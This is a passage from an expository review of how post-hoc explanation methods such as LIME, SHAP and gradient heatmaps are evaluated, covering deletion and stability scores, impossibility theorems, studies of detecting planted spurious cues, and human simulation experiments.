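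For one model, a set of boosted decision trees, F stayed at about 0.62 whether they removed LIME's top three columns or its top 82. They conclude that the score had stopped working because the model was overconfident. The same numbers would also fit a perfect explanation, in which only the top three columns affect the model's output. Removing three columns at random would help show which reading is right.

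They also treat an F near 1 as evidence that the listed columns matter, but under their formula it means that removing those columns barely changes the output. If removing them cuts the output from 0.90 to 0.09, F is only 0.10. The study is small and its scores are unreliable, but the mistake is instructive because a reader who saw only a table of "fidelity" scores could not notice it.

### Why deletion tests may favour LIME

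LIME learns its weights by removing parts of the input and recording the model's output, and a deletion test does much the same. The two may even remove parts in the same way, such as by deleting a word from a text or covering a patch of an image with grey.

The connection is easy to work out if the surrogate fits well. Switching off a set S of parts lowers the surrogate's output by the sum of their weights, so

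predicted comprehensiveness = sum of the weights in S

predicted sufficiency = sum of the weights outside S

Choosing the K parts with the largest positive weights maximizes the first sum and minimizes the second. LIME's list is therefore the list of K parts that its own surrogate predicts will do best on both scores. This holds even if the classifier's outputs on broken inputs are unrelated to how it classifies real ones. A gradient-based method never queries the classifier on broken inputs, so it has no comparable advantage.

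LIME's advantage in a removal test isn't guaranteed. LIME averages over copies of the input with many different parts missing, while the test removes one particular set, and a surrogate that fits badly will mispredict the effect of that removal. The advantage also shrinks when the test uses another kind of replacement, like the altered values in OpenXAI. A fair comparison between LIME and other methods should therefore include at least one replacement that LIME did not use.

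### Retraining after deletion

A model may give odd outputs for images with missing pixels simply because it was not trained on any. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", addresses this by training a new model on such images. The researcher removes the pixels ranked highest by the explanations, does this for every image in the dataset, retrains, and measures how much accuracy drops. A large drop suggests that the explanations identified the important pixels.

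Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues point out that retraining takes a lot of computation and that the retrained model is no longer the model the explanations were about. The second problem is serious when features duplicate each other. Suppose a newsgroup classifier relies entirely on the word "Posting", and an explanation correctly lists it. Once the word is deleted, the retrained classifier can use "Host" instead and do just as well, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. Deletion can also introduce a new clue, because if the deleted area is wolf-shaped in every photo of a wolf, the new model can recognise wolves by the shape of the hole.

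ROAR therefore tests whether the listed pixels contain information that the rest of the image lacks. This is useful for understanding a dataset, but a bank that must justify a decision needs to know what its current model used.

### Stability

Stability tests compare the explanations of nearly identical inputs. One common score is the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

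max over nearby x′ of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where e(x) is the list of attributions for x. Lower is better. In Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues' tests on logistic regression, the average was 2.17 for LIME and 0.17 for SHAP.

In OpenXAI, LIME's stability was in the same range as that of random weights. On the synthetic data, one logarithmic stability score was 12.17 for LIME, 12.34 for random weights and −0.70 for integrated gradients. This instability is a practical problem for a bank, since two applicants with almost the same file could receive different reasons. Its implications for faithfulness are less clear, because a faithful explanation should change if a small change in the file takes the applicant across a threshold in the model.

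A program can also easily achieve perfect stability by listing "income and debt" for every applicant, whatever the model does. Something similar happened in the Madagascar study, where SHAP scored 0.978 out of 1 for stability on the boosted trees and LIME scored 0.658. For some of those cases, SHAP had given every column a weight of zero. Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to every weight so that they could compute a score, so an explanation that was all zeros each time counted as stable.

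### Agreement between methods

If LIME and SHAP give the same reasons, a user may trust both more. Krishna and colleagues proposed six measures of agreement, which OpenXAI also uses to compare explanations with known correct ones. Feature agreement is the share of the top K features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, and sign agreement counts only those that push the output in the same direction. A fourth measure requires both, and the other two compare the order of a chosen set of features.

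Suppose LIME's top three features are, in order, debt, missed payments and income, and SHAP's are missed payments, debt and postcode. Feature agreement is two thirds, but rank agreement is zero because no feature has the same rank in both lists.

Agreement between two lists doesn't show that either is right. For AND and OR, LIME and SHAP can agree perfectly and still leave the user unable to tell which of the two the classifier computes. Two lists can also disagree when neither is wrong. On the HELOC table, the gradients ranked the columns exactly as the coefficients did, while SHAP shared only a fifth of the top columns with them. The model was a readable logistic regression, and the two methods measured different things about it. A user who sees two lists disagree should first find out what each set of numbers means.

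### Checking explanations against measured effects

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, June 2026) applies metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, to explanations. The method is for programs whose correct output nobody knows, so the tester checks relations that should hold between outputs. For example, adding a filter to a search should never produce more results. For explanations, one such relation is that changing a column with a large attribution should move the prediction more than an equal change to a column with a small attribution.

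Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on each of two tables and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. That left 16 models that predict California house prices from 8 columns and 27 that predict red wine quality from 11 chemical measurements. For 50 inputs from each table, they shifted one column at a time and recorded the effect on the prediction.

| | LIME, housing | SHAP, housing | LIME, wine | SHAP, wine |
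|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between attributions and measured effects | 0.711 | 0.626 | 0.313 | 0.290 |
| Cases where the top column failed to move the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 20% | 26% |
| "Irrelevant" columns that still had a noticeable effect | 30% | 33% | 26% | 28% |
| Cases where the ratio of the top two attributions was well off | 33% | 51% | 69% | 70% |

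Both methods do better than random attributions, which would have a rank correlation of about zero. Roughly, a correlation of 0.711 means that LIME puts about three out of four pairs of columns in the right order, and 0.313 means about three out of five, where guessing would get half. That is a weak basis for telling anyone which factor mattered more. Spieker and colleagues attribute the lower wine scores to correlations among the chemical measurements.

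The models predicted numbers rather than classes, and the results depend on how far the researchers shifted each column. Shifting one column at a time can also miss columns that matter, because when two columns are each enough to produce the prediction, as in OR, shifting either one alone shows no effect. LIME's small lead over SHAP may also be a result of the test, since SHAP is not designed to predict the effect of a small shift.

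The study also compared explanations across models. On the wine data, LIME ranked the same column first for nearly every pair of models, although some were random forests and others were boosted trees. On the housing data, LIME's top columns differed in only 3% of comparisons. SHAP's top columns differed in 10% to 12% of comparisons on both datasets. The models may all rely on the same column, or LIME may be hiding real differences between them. Spieker and colleagues don't determine which. This matters when people use LIME to choose between models, because explanations that look alike for every model can't help them choose.

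### Ratings by language models

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, September 2026) uses a language model's ratings instead of measurements. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. It rated each explanation in four roles: developer, data scientist, manager and end user. The full experiment produced over 17,000 sets of ratings.

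GPT-5.4 had to judge faithfulness, meaning how closely the explanation reflects "the real reasoning of the ML model", without being able to query the model. It received a description of the task, the type of model, the name of the explanation method, the prediction, some of the input's values and the explanation. From these, it could only judge how faithful such an explanation was likely to be.

The choice of explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in rated faithfulness, with SHAP rated highest, so the ratings may largely reflect what the language model had learned about each method's reputation. Of the models, logistic regression got the highest faithfulness ratings, as textbooks would lead one to expect. For SHAP and LIME, rated faithfulness had a correlation of −0.127 with a deletion score and 0.749 with a measure of how stable the feature ranking was. Hu Fleischhauer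 and colleagues note that the second correlation may arise simply because SHAP is both more stable and more highly rated than LIME.

They also asked 48 people to rate six explanations of predictions about telephone customers. Across the four text-only explanations and eight qualities, the average human and GPT-5.4 ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693. For actionability alone, the correlation was −0.894, although each single-quality correlation rests on only four explanations. This check did not include LIME. Neither the people nor GPT-5.4 could query the model, so their agreement is not evidence that the explanations were faithful.

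Ratings like these can cheaply measure the plausibility, and perhaps the clarity, of thousands of explanations. GPT-5.4 gave lower simplicity ratings in the role of an end user than in that of a developer, a difference that could help a bank spot a badly worded notice. To test whether the faithfulness ratings respond to faithfulness at all, researchers could shuffle the weights in some explanations and see whether the ratings fall.

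### What attributions cannot reveal

Better scores would not help if the attributions lacked the information that a user needs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can happen with a large class of methods. Suppose a user wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's refusal score, and has only the attributions to go on. The theorem assumes the following:

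- The method is complete, which means that the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the output for this applicant minus the average output over a set of baseline examples.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of functions of one column each, every column gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.
- Income can take any value in a range around the applicant's, and some baseline examples lie outside the narrower range that the user is asking about.
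- The model could be any of a rich family, in which any behaviour near the applicant can occur together with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Let sensitivity be the chance that the user correctly answers "lower" for the least favourable model where that is true, and specificity the chance of correctly answering "raise" for the least favourable model where that is true. Then, however the user interprets the attributions,

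specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "raise" gives a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. Both strategies reach the limit, so in the worst case the attributions are no better than a guess.

The simplest case has one column, income, and one baseline example. The applicant earns 40,000 and the baseline applicant earns 20,000. Two models both return 0.3 for the applicant and 0.5 for the baseline, so completeness requires an attribution of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 in both cases. But near 40,000, one model's score falls as income increases and the other's rises. The attribution doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the scores at the two incomes. The general proof similarly keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value.

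SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear, so the theorem covers them. LIME is not complete, since its surrogate for AND returned 0.75 instead of 1, so the theorem does not cover it. But the default LIME for tables has much the same weakness. With a wide kernel, a column's weight depends only on the average outputs inside and outside the applicant's bin, so two models with the same averages get the same weight even if one model's output rises within the bin and the other's falls.

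The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions may do better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For a family of simple curves with a random coefficient, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagreed with the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether the attributions could be used to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did on images.

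Their version of LIME made copies of the input by adding a small amount of random noise, without binning the features, and treated each pixel of an image as a separate feature. Its good results on tabular data are therefore evidence for a more local version of LIME than the one most people use, and its poor results on images may not apply to LIME with superpixels.

They suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a real effect more than 90% of the time without ever reporting one that isn't there. Many questions require far fewer queries. For example, a bank that wants to know whether an extra 5,000 of income would have changed a decision can run the model once more with the higher income.

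## Finding a flaw that the user has not been told about

The bank can use direct queries only to answer questions it has thought to ask, such as whether a different postcode would have changed a decision. Explanations would be most valuable for finding flaws that nobody suspects yet.

Confirming a suspected cue is much easier than discovering an unknown one, because the user can pick an input that contains the cue and check whether the explanation highlights it. Without a suspicion to test, the user must come across such an input by chance, notice what the explanation highlights, and realise that it shouldn't matter. If one input in a hundred contains the cue, someone who reads ten explanations has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of seeing it, and would have to read about 300 to reach 95%.

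### Planted cues in X-rays and dog photos

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help users discover a flaw they have not been told about in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and who does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. The scenario is realistic, since an earlier team found that a network that detected hip fractures relied on the type of scanner.

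They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted by the severity of arthritis, and photos of ten dog breeds. The classifiers were a small six-layer network and ResNet-50, a standard image network. They planted three cues in the training images, each in one class only: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of children in the pre-puberty group.

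A network might ignore a planted cue, so they checked each one with a spurious score:

score = P( f(x with the cue added) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the class the network chooses for an image x without the cue, and j is the class the cue goes with. Suppose the network assigns 1,000 untagged X-rays to age groups other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 900 of them into the pre-puberty group, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as flawed if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

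The spurious score is the same kind of test as changing the postcode on a loan application. It measures reliance on a known cue more directly than any explanation does, so the main reason to use an explanation method would be to find cues that nobody has named.

### Heatmaps from flawed and sound networks

The study tested four attribution methods, all of which use the network's gradients to produce a heatmap of the image. A plain gradient measures how sharply the output changes with each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation ignores negative signals when tracing the output back to the pixels.

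To compare heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They defined three measures:

- Known-cue detection compares a flawed network's heatmap, for an image with the cue, with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern compares the heatmaps of a flawed and a sound network for an image without the cue. A high value is bad, because the flawed network then looks normal.
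- False alarm compares the heatmaps of a flawed and a sound network for an image with the cue. A high value is bad, because the sound network then looks flawed. A variant compares the sound network's heatmap with the ideal map.

These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
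| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they did not do this for the blur. Known-cue detection for the blur fell to between 0.13 and 0.21 on the hand X-rays.

But the heatmaps of sound networks also resembled the tag. On the dog photos, similarity to the ideal map was 0.71 to 0.88 for flawed networks and 0.73 to 0.81 for sound ones. With plain gradients, the sound networks scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. A user who saw the tag highlighted on a dog photo would have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it.

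Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal the tag or the stripes to a user who sees only images without them. The cause-for-concern values are weak support for this. For three of the four methods they lie between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the study's own scale, so the flawed networks' heatmaps did differ from those of the sound networks. The difference may still be useless in practice, because an engineer has no sound version of the network for comparison, and the heatmaps of two sound networks trained from different random starting points may differ just as much.

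The study also tested concept activation and influence functions. In concept activation, the user supplies example images of a concept, such as a wrist, and the method measures how sensitive the network's prediction of a class is to that concept. This exposed the flawed network when the researchers supplied the tag as a concept, but when they supplied only the parts of the hand that radiologists examine, the concept rankings of flawed and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. They ranked tagged training images highly when the test image had a tag, so the user again had to know which test image to pick.

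### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a blinded test with 200 people, because similarity scores don't measure what a person would notice. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave their reasons. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept activation scores, influential training images or, in the score-only condition, just the predictions.

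| Median rating | Sound, not warned | Sound, warned | Flawed, not warned | Flawed, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user doesn't know the cue. By a strict standard, this conclusion is right. People who had received no warning gave a median answer of 3, the middle of the scale, so they did not reject the flawed classifier, and an engineer who answered "3" might well have approved it.

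However, the flawed classifier's median was a point lower with explanations (3) than without them (4), and the difference was statistically significant for all three methods. With SmoothGrad and concept activation, the sound classifier's median stayed at 4, so these explanations may have helped people tell the two classifiers apart. With influence functions, both classifiers had a median of 3, which looks more like general caution. Calling the explanations "ineffective" is too strong if it means that they made no difference.

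The one-point drop is weak evidence, though. On a five-point scale, a median can move by a whole point when a few people change their minds. In the score-only condition, people who had been warned rated the flawed classifier above the sound one, which makes little sense and suggests that the medians are noisy. A lower rating also doesn't prove that anyone found the cue. A count of the people who named it in their reasons, like the count of snow answers in the husky experiment, would be better evidence.

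The results for people who were warned are probably stronger evidence against attributions. With SmoothGrad, the flawed classifier's median was still 3 after the warning. Only concept activation lowered it to 2.

Only 21 of the participants were machine learning practitioners and 30 were researchers, while 99 had little or no familiarity with machine learning. Professionals might have done better, although judging a dog classifier takes no special knowledge of the subject.

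### What carries over to LIME

Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or any other method that works by altering the input. Some of their findings should still apply to LIME, but others probably don't.

Clean inputs are a problem here too, because LIME cannot highlight a tag in an untagged X-ray, just as it could not highlight snow in the husky photo that had none. To find the flaw, the user has to choose a tagged X-ray and use LIME to explain the class associated with the tag.

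Even in a tagged image, LIME may not isolate the tag, because it starts by dividing the image into patches called superpixels. If the tag shares a superpixel with part of the hand, LIME will highlight both, and a user who expects to see the hand may not notice the tag. In an appendix, Adebayo and colleagues used similar segmentation algorithms as a first step towards finding concepts automatically. The algorithms separated the tag into its own patch in only 25% of the images, and they were ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

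LIME could also easily miss the blur, just as it could miss smooth snow, because a patch filled with its average colour is still smooth.

LIME should raise fewer false alarms over the tag than the gradient methods did. If a classifier ignores the tag, covering it doesn't change the output, so a patch that contains only the tag gets a weight close to zero. Gradient methods, in contrast, can highlight a bold tag even when the network makes no real use of it. This difference is a good reason not to apply the study's false-alarm figures to LIME, but LIME has other sources of false alarms, such as an object that the software cuts into many patches.

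It is harder to judge how far the user study's results apply elsewhere. People who failed to act on a heatmap might do better with a few clearly outlined patches or a list of words. Text is the most favourable case for LIME, since a list can contain the word "Posting" itself. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Bastings and colleagues planted cues in text in a similar way in 2021 and found that the success of attribution methods depended on the task, the cue and the dataset. So success with one planted word doesn't show that the method will find a different kind of cue in another dataset.

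### Information that people cannot see

Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argued in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the three similarity measures are unreliable and that heatmaps contain more information than people can use.

The first test used made-up explanations for a classifier that relies on a stripe. The ideal heatmaps highlighted the stripe whenever it was present, and the random ones were noise. The ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 on known-cue detection and the random ones scored 0.965. The respective scores were 0.991 and 0.996 on cause for concern, and 0.990 and 0.996 on false alarm. Judged by these scores alone, noise would seem nearly as good as a perfect explanation.

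This criticism may not apply fully to the original study. Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity below 0.0003 for two random images, while Cardozo and colleagues got 0.996 for random heatmaps. A difference in settings could explain the gap, because the formula for structural similarity contains constants that depend on the assumed range of pixel values, and it gives nearly 1 for almost any pair of images if that range is far too wide. Even so, the measures are hard to interpret without a random baseline computed in the same way.

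Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different score, based on how well a second classifier, the detector, can tell from a single explanation whether the network behind it is flawed. For each planted cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks on simple pictures of shapes. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and the score is its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Guessing would get 50%, and the detector got 51% with random heatmaps.

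The table gives the detector's accuracy with heatmaps from integrated gradients. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The two image datasets are dSprites and 3dshapes.

| | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, all images | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| dSprites, cue absent, image from the cue's class | 84% | 90% | 86% |
| dSprites, cue absent, image from another class | 59% | 69% | 61% |
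| 3dshapes, all images | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The most surprising results are for images without the cue. When a flawed network receives an image from the cue's class with no stripe, the heatmap may highlight where the stripe would normally be. On 3dshapes, the detector was nearly always right even for images from other classes, where Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the heatmaps that would alert a person to the flaw.

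These findings are compatible with the blinded test, since a heatmap can contain traces of a flaw that software can detect but people can't. Nobody had described the cue to the detector, but unlike the participants, it had learned from labelled heatmaps of 140 networks, half of them with exactly the flaw it had to find. An engineer with one network and no labelled examples would find it much harder to detect such a flaw.

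The detector may also be responding to side effects of the cue. A network that can rely on an easy cue may train differently throughout, and its heatmaps could differ in ways unrelated to the cue's location. The detector would still be useful for screening, but only if it worked on cues it had not been trained on. A fair test would be to train it on squares and stripes and then try it on noise. Even if it passed, most alarms from a detector with 80% accuracy would be false if only one network in ten is flawed.

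Cardozo and colleagues did not test LIME either. Its explanations of clean images would probably show fewer traces, because LIME can't remove a cue that isn't in the image.

### Looking in the training data

When a cue is missing from the input, Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for it in the training images. They put a red square in the corner of every training photo of a sheep, left the photos of cows alone, and trained a network to tell the two apart. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one of these mistakes, the attribution method Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, which would show a user that the network used the right part of the image but not why it got the animal wrong.

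The method finds the training photos that matter most for the prediction. It computes the change in the network's parameters that would reduce its error on the test photo, does the same for each training photo, and looks for training photos where the two changes point in the same direction. It then measures how much each pixel of those photos contributes to the match. The most influential photos were of sheep with the square, and the heatmap highlighted the square.

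Only one photo illustrates this in the main experiment, although in a further analysis the square gained importance as more of the training photos contained it. Bacha and George did not test whether people could find an unknown cue in this way. The method also needs access to the training data and the network's internal workings, which a bank that buys its model from a supplier may not have.

### Sorting thousands of explanations

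Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a 2019 method by Lapuschkin and colleagues, sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of images. A highlighted corner that a person might dismiss as an oddity in one heatmap is hard to dismiss when it appears in hundreds. The team found a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo.

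Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the steps. The user computes a heatmap for every image, usually shrinks it, and measures the similarity of each pair of neighbouring heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ with

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between the heatmaps and σ is a width, as in LIME's kernel. Heatmaps that aren't among each other's nearest neighbours get a similarity of zero. The similarities define a network of links between heatmaps, and a standard technique called spectral clustering divides it into groups with strong links inside them. A person then looks at each group and decides whether it reflects a sensible way of classifying.

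In one example, half of the handwritten zeros in the training data are red and all other digits are white. The heatmaps for zeros fall into two clear groups, one where the classifier uses colour and one where it uses shape. Nobody has to suggest colour in advance. This answers part of the objection from the blinded test, since the user no longer has to pick the right image by luck.

Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy struggled under harder conditions, with severe imbalance and complex features. Their datasets were small, typically with 800 training images, and the cue matched the label 98% of the time in at least one class. The smallest groups, where the cue and the label disagreed, had only eight training images. Imbalance may cause trouble because, if nearly every image in a class has the cue, nearly all the heatmaps look alike and there is no second group to compare with the first. The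 strongest cues may therefore be among the hardest to find by sorting heatmaps.

Sorting also depends on what the explanations can represent. If a bank's records system loses part of the payment history of people who move, sorting would group them with applicants whose history really is short, and the group would look reasonable.

For images, LIME's explanations are hard to sort because each photo has its own superpixels. Heatmaps are easier to compare because they can be matched by position, but this works best for cues that stay in one place. For cues spread over the whole image, Delzer and Bender suggest using attributions from deeper layers of the network, where colour or texture may have a separate signal.

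They also tested methods for correcting flawed classifiers, and the most consistently effective one, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, doesn't require anyone to name the cue either. Software changes each image just enough to flip the classifier's answer, and a teacher judges whether the correct label has changed too. If a face is still not smiling but the classifier now labels it "smiling" because the watermark is bolder, the teacher rejects the change, and the altered image is added to the training data with its correct label. This is easier for the teacher than noticing an odd patch in a heatmap. But the teacher in such experiments can be a second, unbiased classifier, so good results don't show that people would do as well.

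### Cues that people cannot see but can name

People can't recognize some cues even when an explanation highlights them. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't identify the features that reveal it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which replaces visual inspection with a statistical comparison of three networks. The first is the network being audited. The second learns the same task from data in which the suspected attribute, such as sex, is balanced across the labels. The third learns to predict that attribute.

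OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by importance for each network, and takes the median rank over all test images. It then asks whether the audited network and the attribute network favour the same regions, beyond what the balanced network would lead one to expect. To do this, it predicts both rankings from the balanced network's ranking and correlates what is left over:

ρ = corr(e_audited, e_attribute)

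where each e is the part of a ranking that the balanced network's ranking doesn't predict.

In one experiment the training data had 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who weren't blond, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who weren't blond. Across this task, a chest X-ray task and a brain scan task, ρ ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 for the biased networks. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, ρ fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. OSCAR thus showed a difference between the biased and balanced face networks that a common check misses, because a network can contain information about an attribute without relying on it much. A simple probe could read gender from the balanced network's internal features almost as well as from the biased one's, scoring 0.972 against 0.982 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

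Achara and colleagues mostly used Grad-CAM, but OSCAR works with any method that scores regions, so in principle it could use LIME. OSCAR can define one set of superpixels for all the images, which avoids having to compare different patches between photos. This wouldn't work for holiday photos, for example, because the images have to line up, as faces and X-rays roughly do.

OSCAR doesn't need the cue's location marked, but it does need a label for the suspected attribute on every training image. It is a very good way for a hospital to confirm a suspicion that a network uses the patient's sex, and to see where in the scan the network finds it. But it can't reveal that the network uses scanner type if nobody has thought to label the scanners.

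*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, a follow-up by Achara, Manickam and colleagues (August 2026), combines the comparison of three networks with sorting. It makes a map for each image and sorts the maps into eight recurring patterns, because one average map for a whole dataset can hide a cue that appears in different places in different images. The ten most typical images of one pattern in the face data mostly showed blond men, and the classifier got nine of them wrong. Among held-out images, the 20% that the patterns marked as riskiest contained well over 20% of the errors.

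The patterns are better evidence of where a network fails than of why. When the researchers covered the regions thought to carry the cue, accuracy often stayed the same or improved, as hoped, but the gap between the best and worst groups of people sometimes shrank and sometimes grew. The method also requires a known attribute. Other methods group a model's errors without one, but according to the 2026 follow-up, they identify which cases go wrong, not which cue is responsible.

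### When the explanation improves more than the classifier

All these methods rely on the assumption that a flawed classifier will produce explanations that look wrong somewhere. The November 2026 study by Dembinsky and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this when developers have trained the classifier to produce sensible-looking explanations. The study covered LIME, SHAP, Occlusion and three gradient methods.

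Because the researchers had planted the cues, they could test reliance directly, by giving the classifier pictures with only the object and pictures with only the cue:

preference for the object = accuracy on object-only pictures − accuracy on cue-only pictures

In one case, a coloured square in the corner matched the label 95% of the time, and the researchers combined several kinds of training to counter its influence. The classifier became more accurate when the square was random, it relied more on the object, and its explanations moved towards the object. A user would reasonably have concluded from these changes that the problem was gone, even though the explanations had become less faithful by a deletion-type score for all the explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the training moved the explanations further towards the object than it moved the classifier's behaviour.

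The classifier also sometimes improved while the faithfulness score fell. Training on pictures with the background removed raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average once the cue was random, more than any training that targeted the explanations. Where the cue was a background that matched the label 95% of the time, this training made the classifier rely more on the object, but the faithfulness score fell for all six methods, including LIME. A lower score on such a test therefore doesn't show that the classifier has become worse.

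The training used gradients to judge the explanations, and gradient heatmaps improved the most in appearance. LIME, SHAP and Occlusion changed less, and less consistently, which is somewhat encouraging for LIME. An auditor who suspects that a developer has tuned a model's explanations would do well to check the model with a method the developer did not use in training.

The study did not test whether people could find the cues. The researchers could measure reliance directly only because they knew which part of the picture was the cue, so their measure would not have helped the engineer with the knee X-rays.

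## Whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output

Someone who understands why a bank's model refused one applicant should be better at guessing what it will do with the next. Researchers can test people's predictions on any classifier by comparing them with its actual outputs, whereas testing whether people can find a flaw requires a classifier with a known flaw.

Forward simulation tests whether people can predict a classifier's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of that input. For example, a loan officer might learn that the model refused an applicant with missed payments and high debt, and then predict whether it would still refuse the applicant if the debt were paid off.

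An explanation can easily give the answer away. LIME's output can include the surrogate's own prediction, so a person who sees the explanation of a test input can copy the answer without understanding anything. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this in forward simulation by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another. They took three more precautions:

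- People first made predictions without explanations. Common sense alone gets many answers right, so only the change from this baseline says anything about the explanations.
- The model was wrong on half of the test inputs. Otherwise, people could do well by giving the correct label themselves and assuming that the model would agree.
- Everyone had to answer every question. A method like Anchors, whose rules each cover few inputs, would look better than it is if people could skip the inputs that no rule covers.

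### Film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with a network's predictions and then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the network's output on the new inputs again.

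Besides LIME and Anchors, the study included a decision boundary method, which shows a series of small edits that flips the prediction, and a prototype method, which shows a similar known case. The prototype method is a separate classifier with explanations built in, so it isn't a post-hoc explanation. A fifth condition combined all four methods. Without explanations, the students correctly predicted 62.7% of the outputs for reviews and 70.7% for incomes. The table shows their gains with explanations in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, combining both versions of the test.

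| | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 |
| Anchors | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 |
| All four combined | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 |

Only LIME on the income data produced a clear gain (p = 0.014). This is encouraging for a bank, whose data also come in tables. But even if no method had any effect, at least one of ten comparisons would look this strong about 13% of the time. The result also comes from only 179 answers, probably given by three or four people, since the average student gave 56 answers per method. Students who saw LIME together with the other three explanations gained almost nothing. The extra material may have distracted them, or LIME's gain may have been partly luck.

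The interval for film reviews includes a gain of 10 points, so LIME could still help people with text. LIME's results for text and tables differ by about 10 points, with a margin of error of roughly 13, so that difference is uncertain too.

The study had no group that went through the examples twice without explanations, so practice could account for some of the gain. Practice probably doesn't account for much of it, because it would have helped the other groups too, and several of them barely improved.

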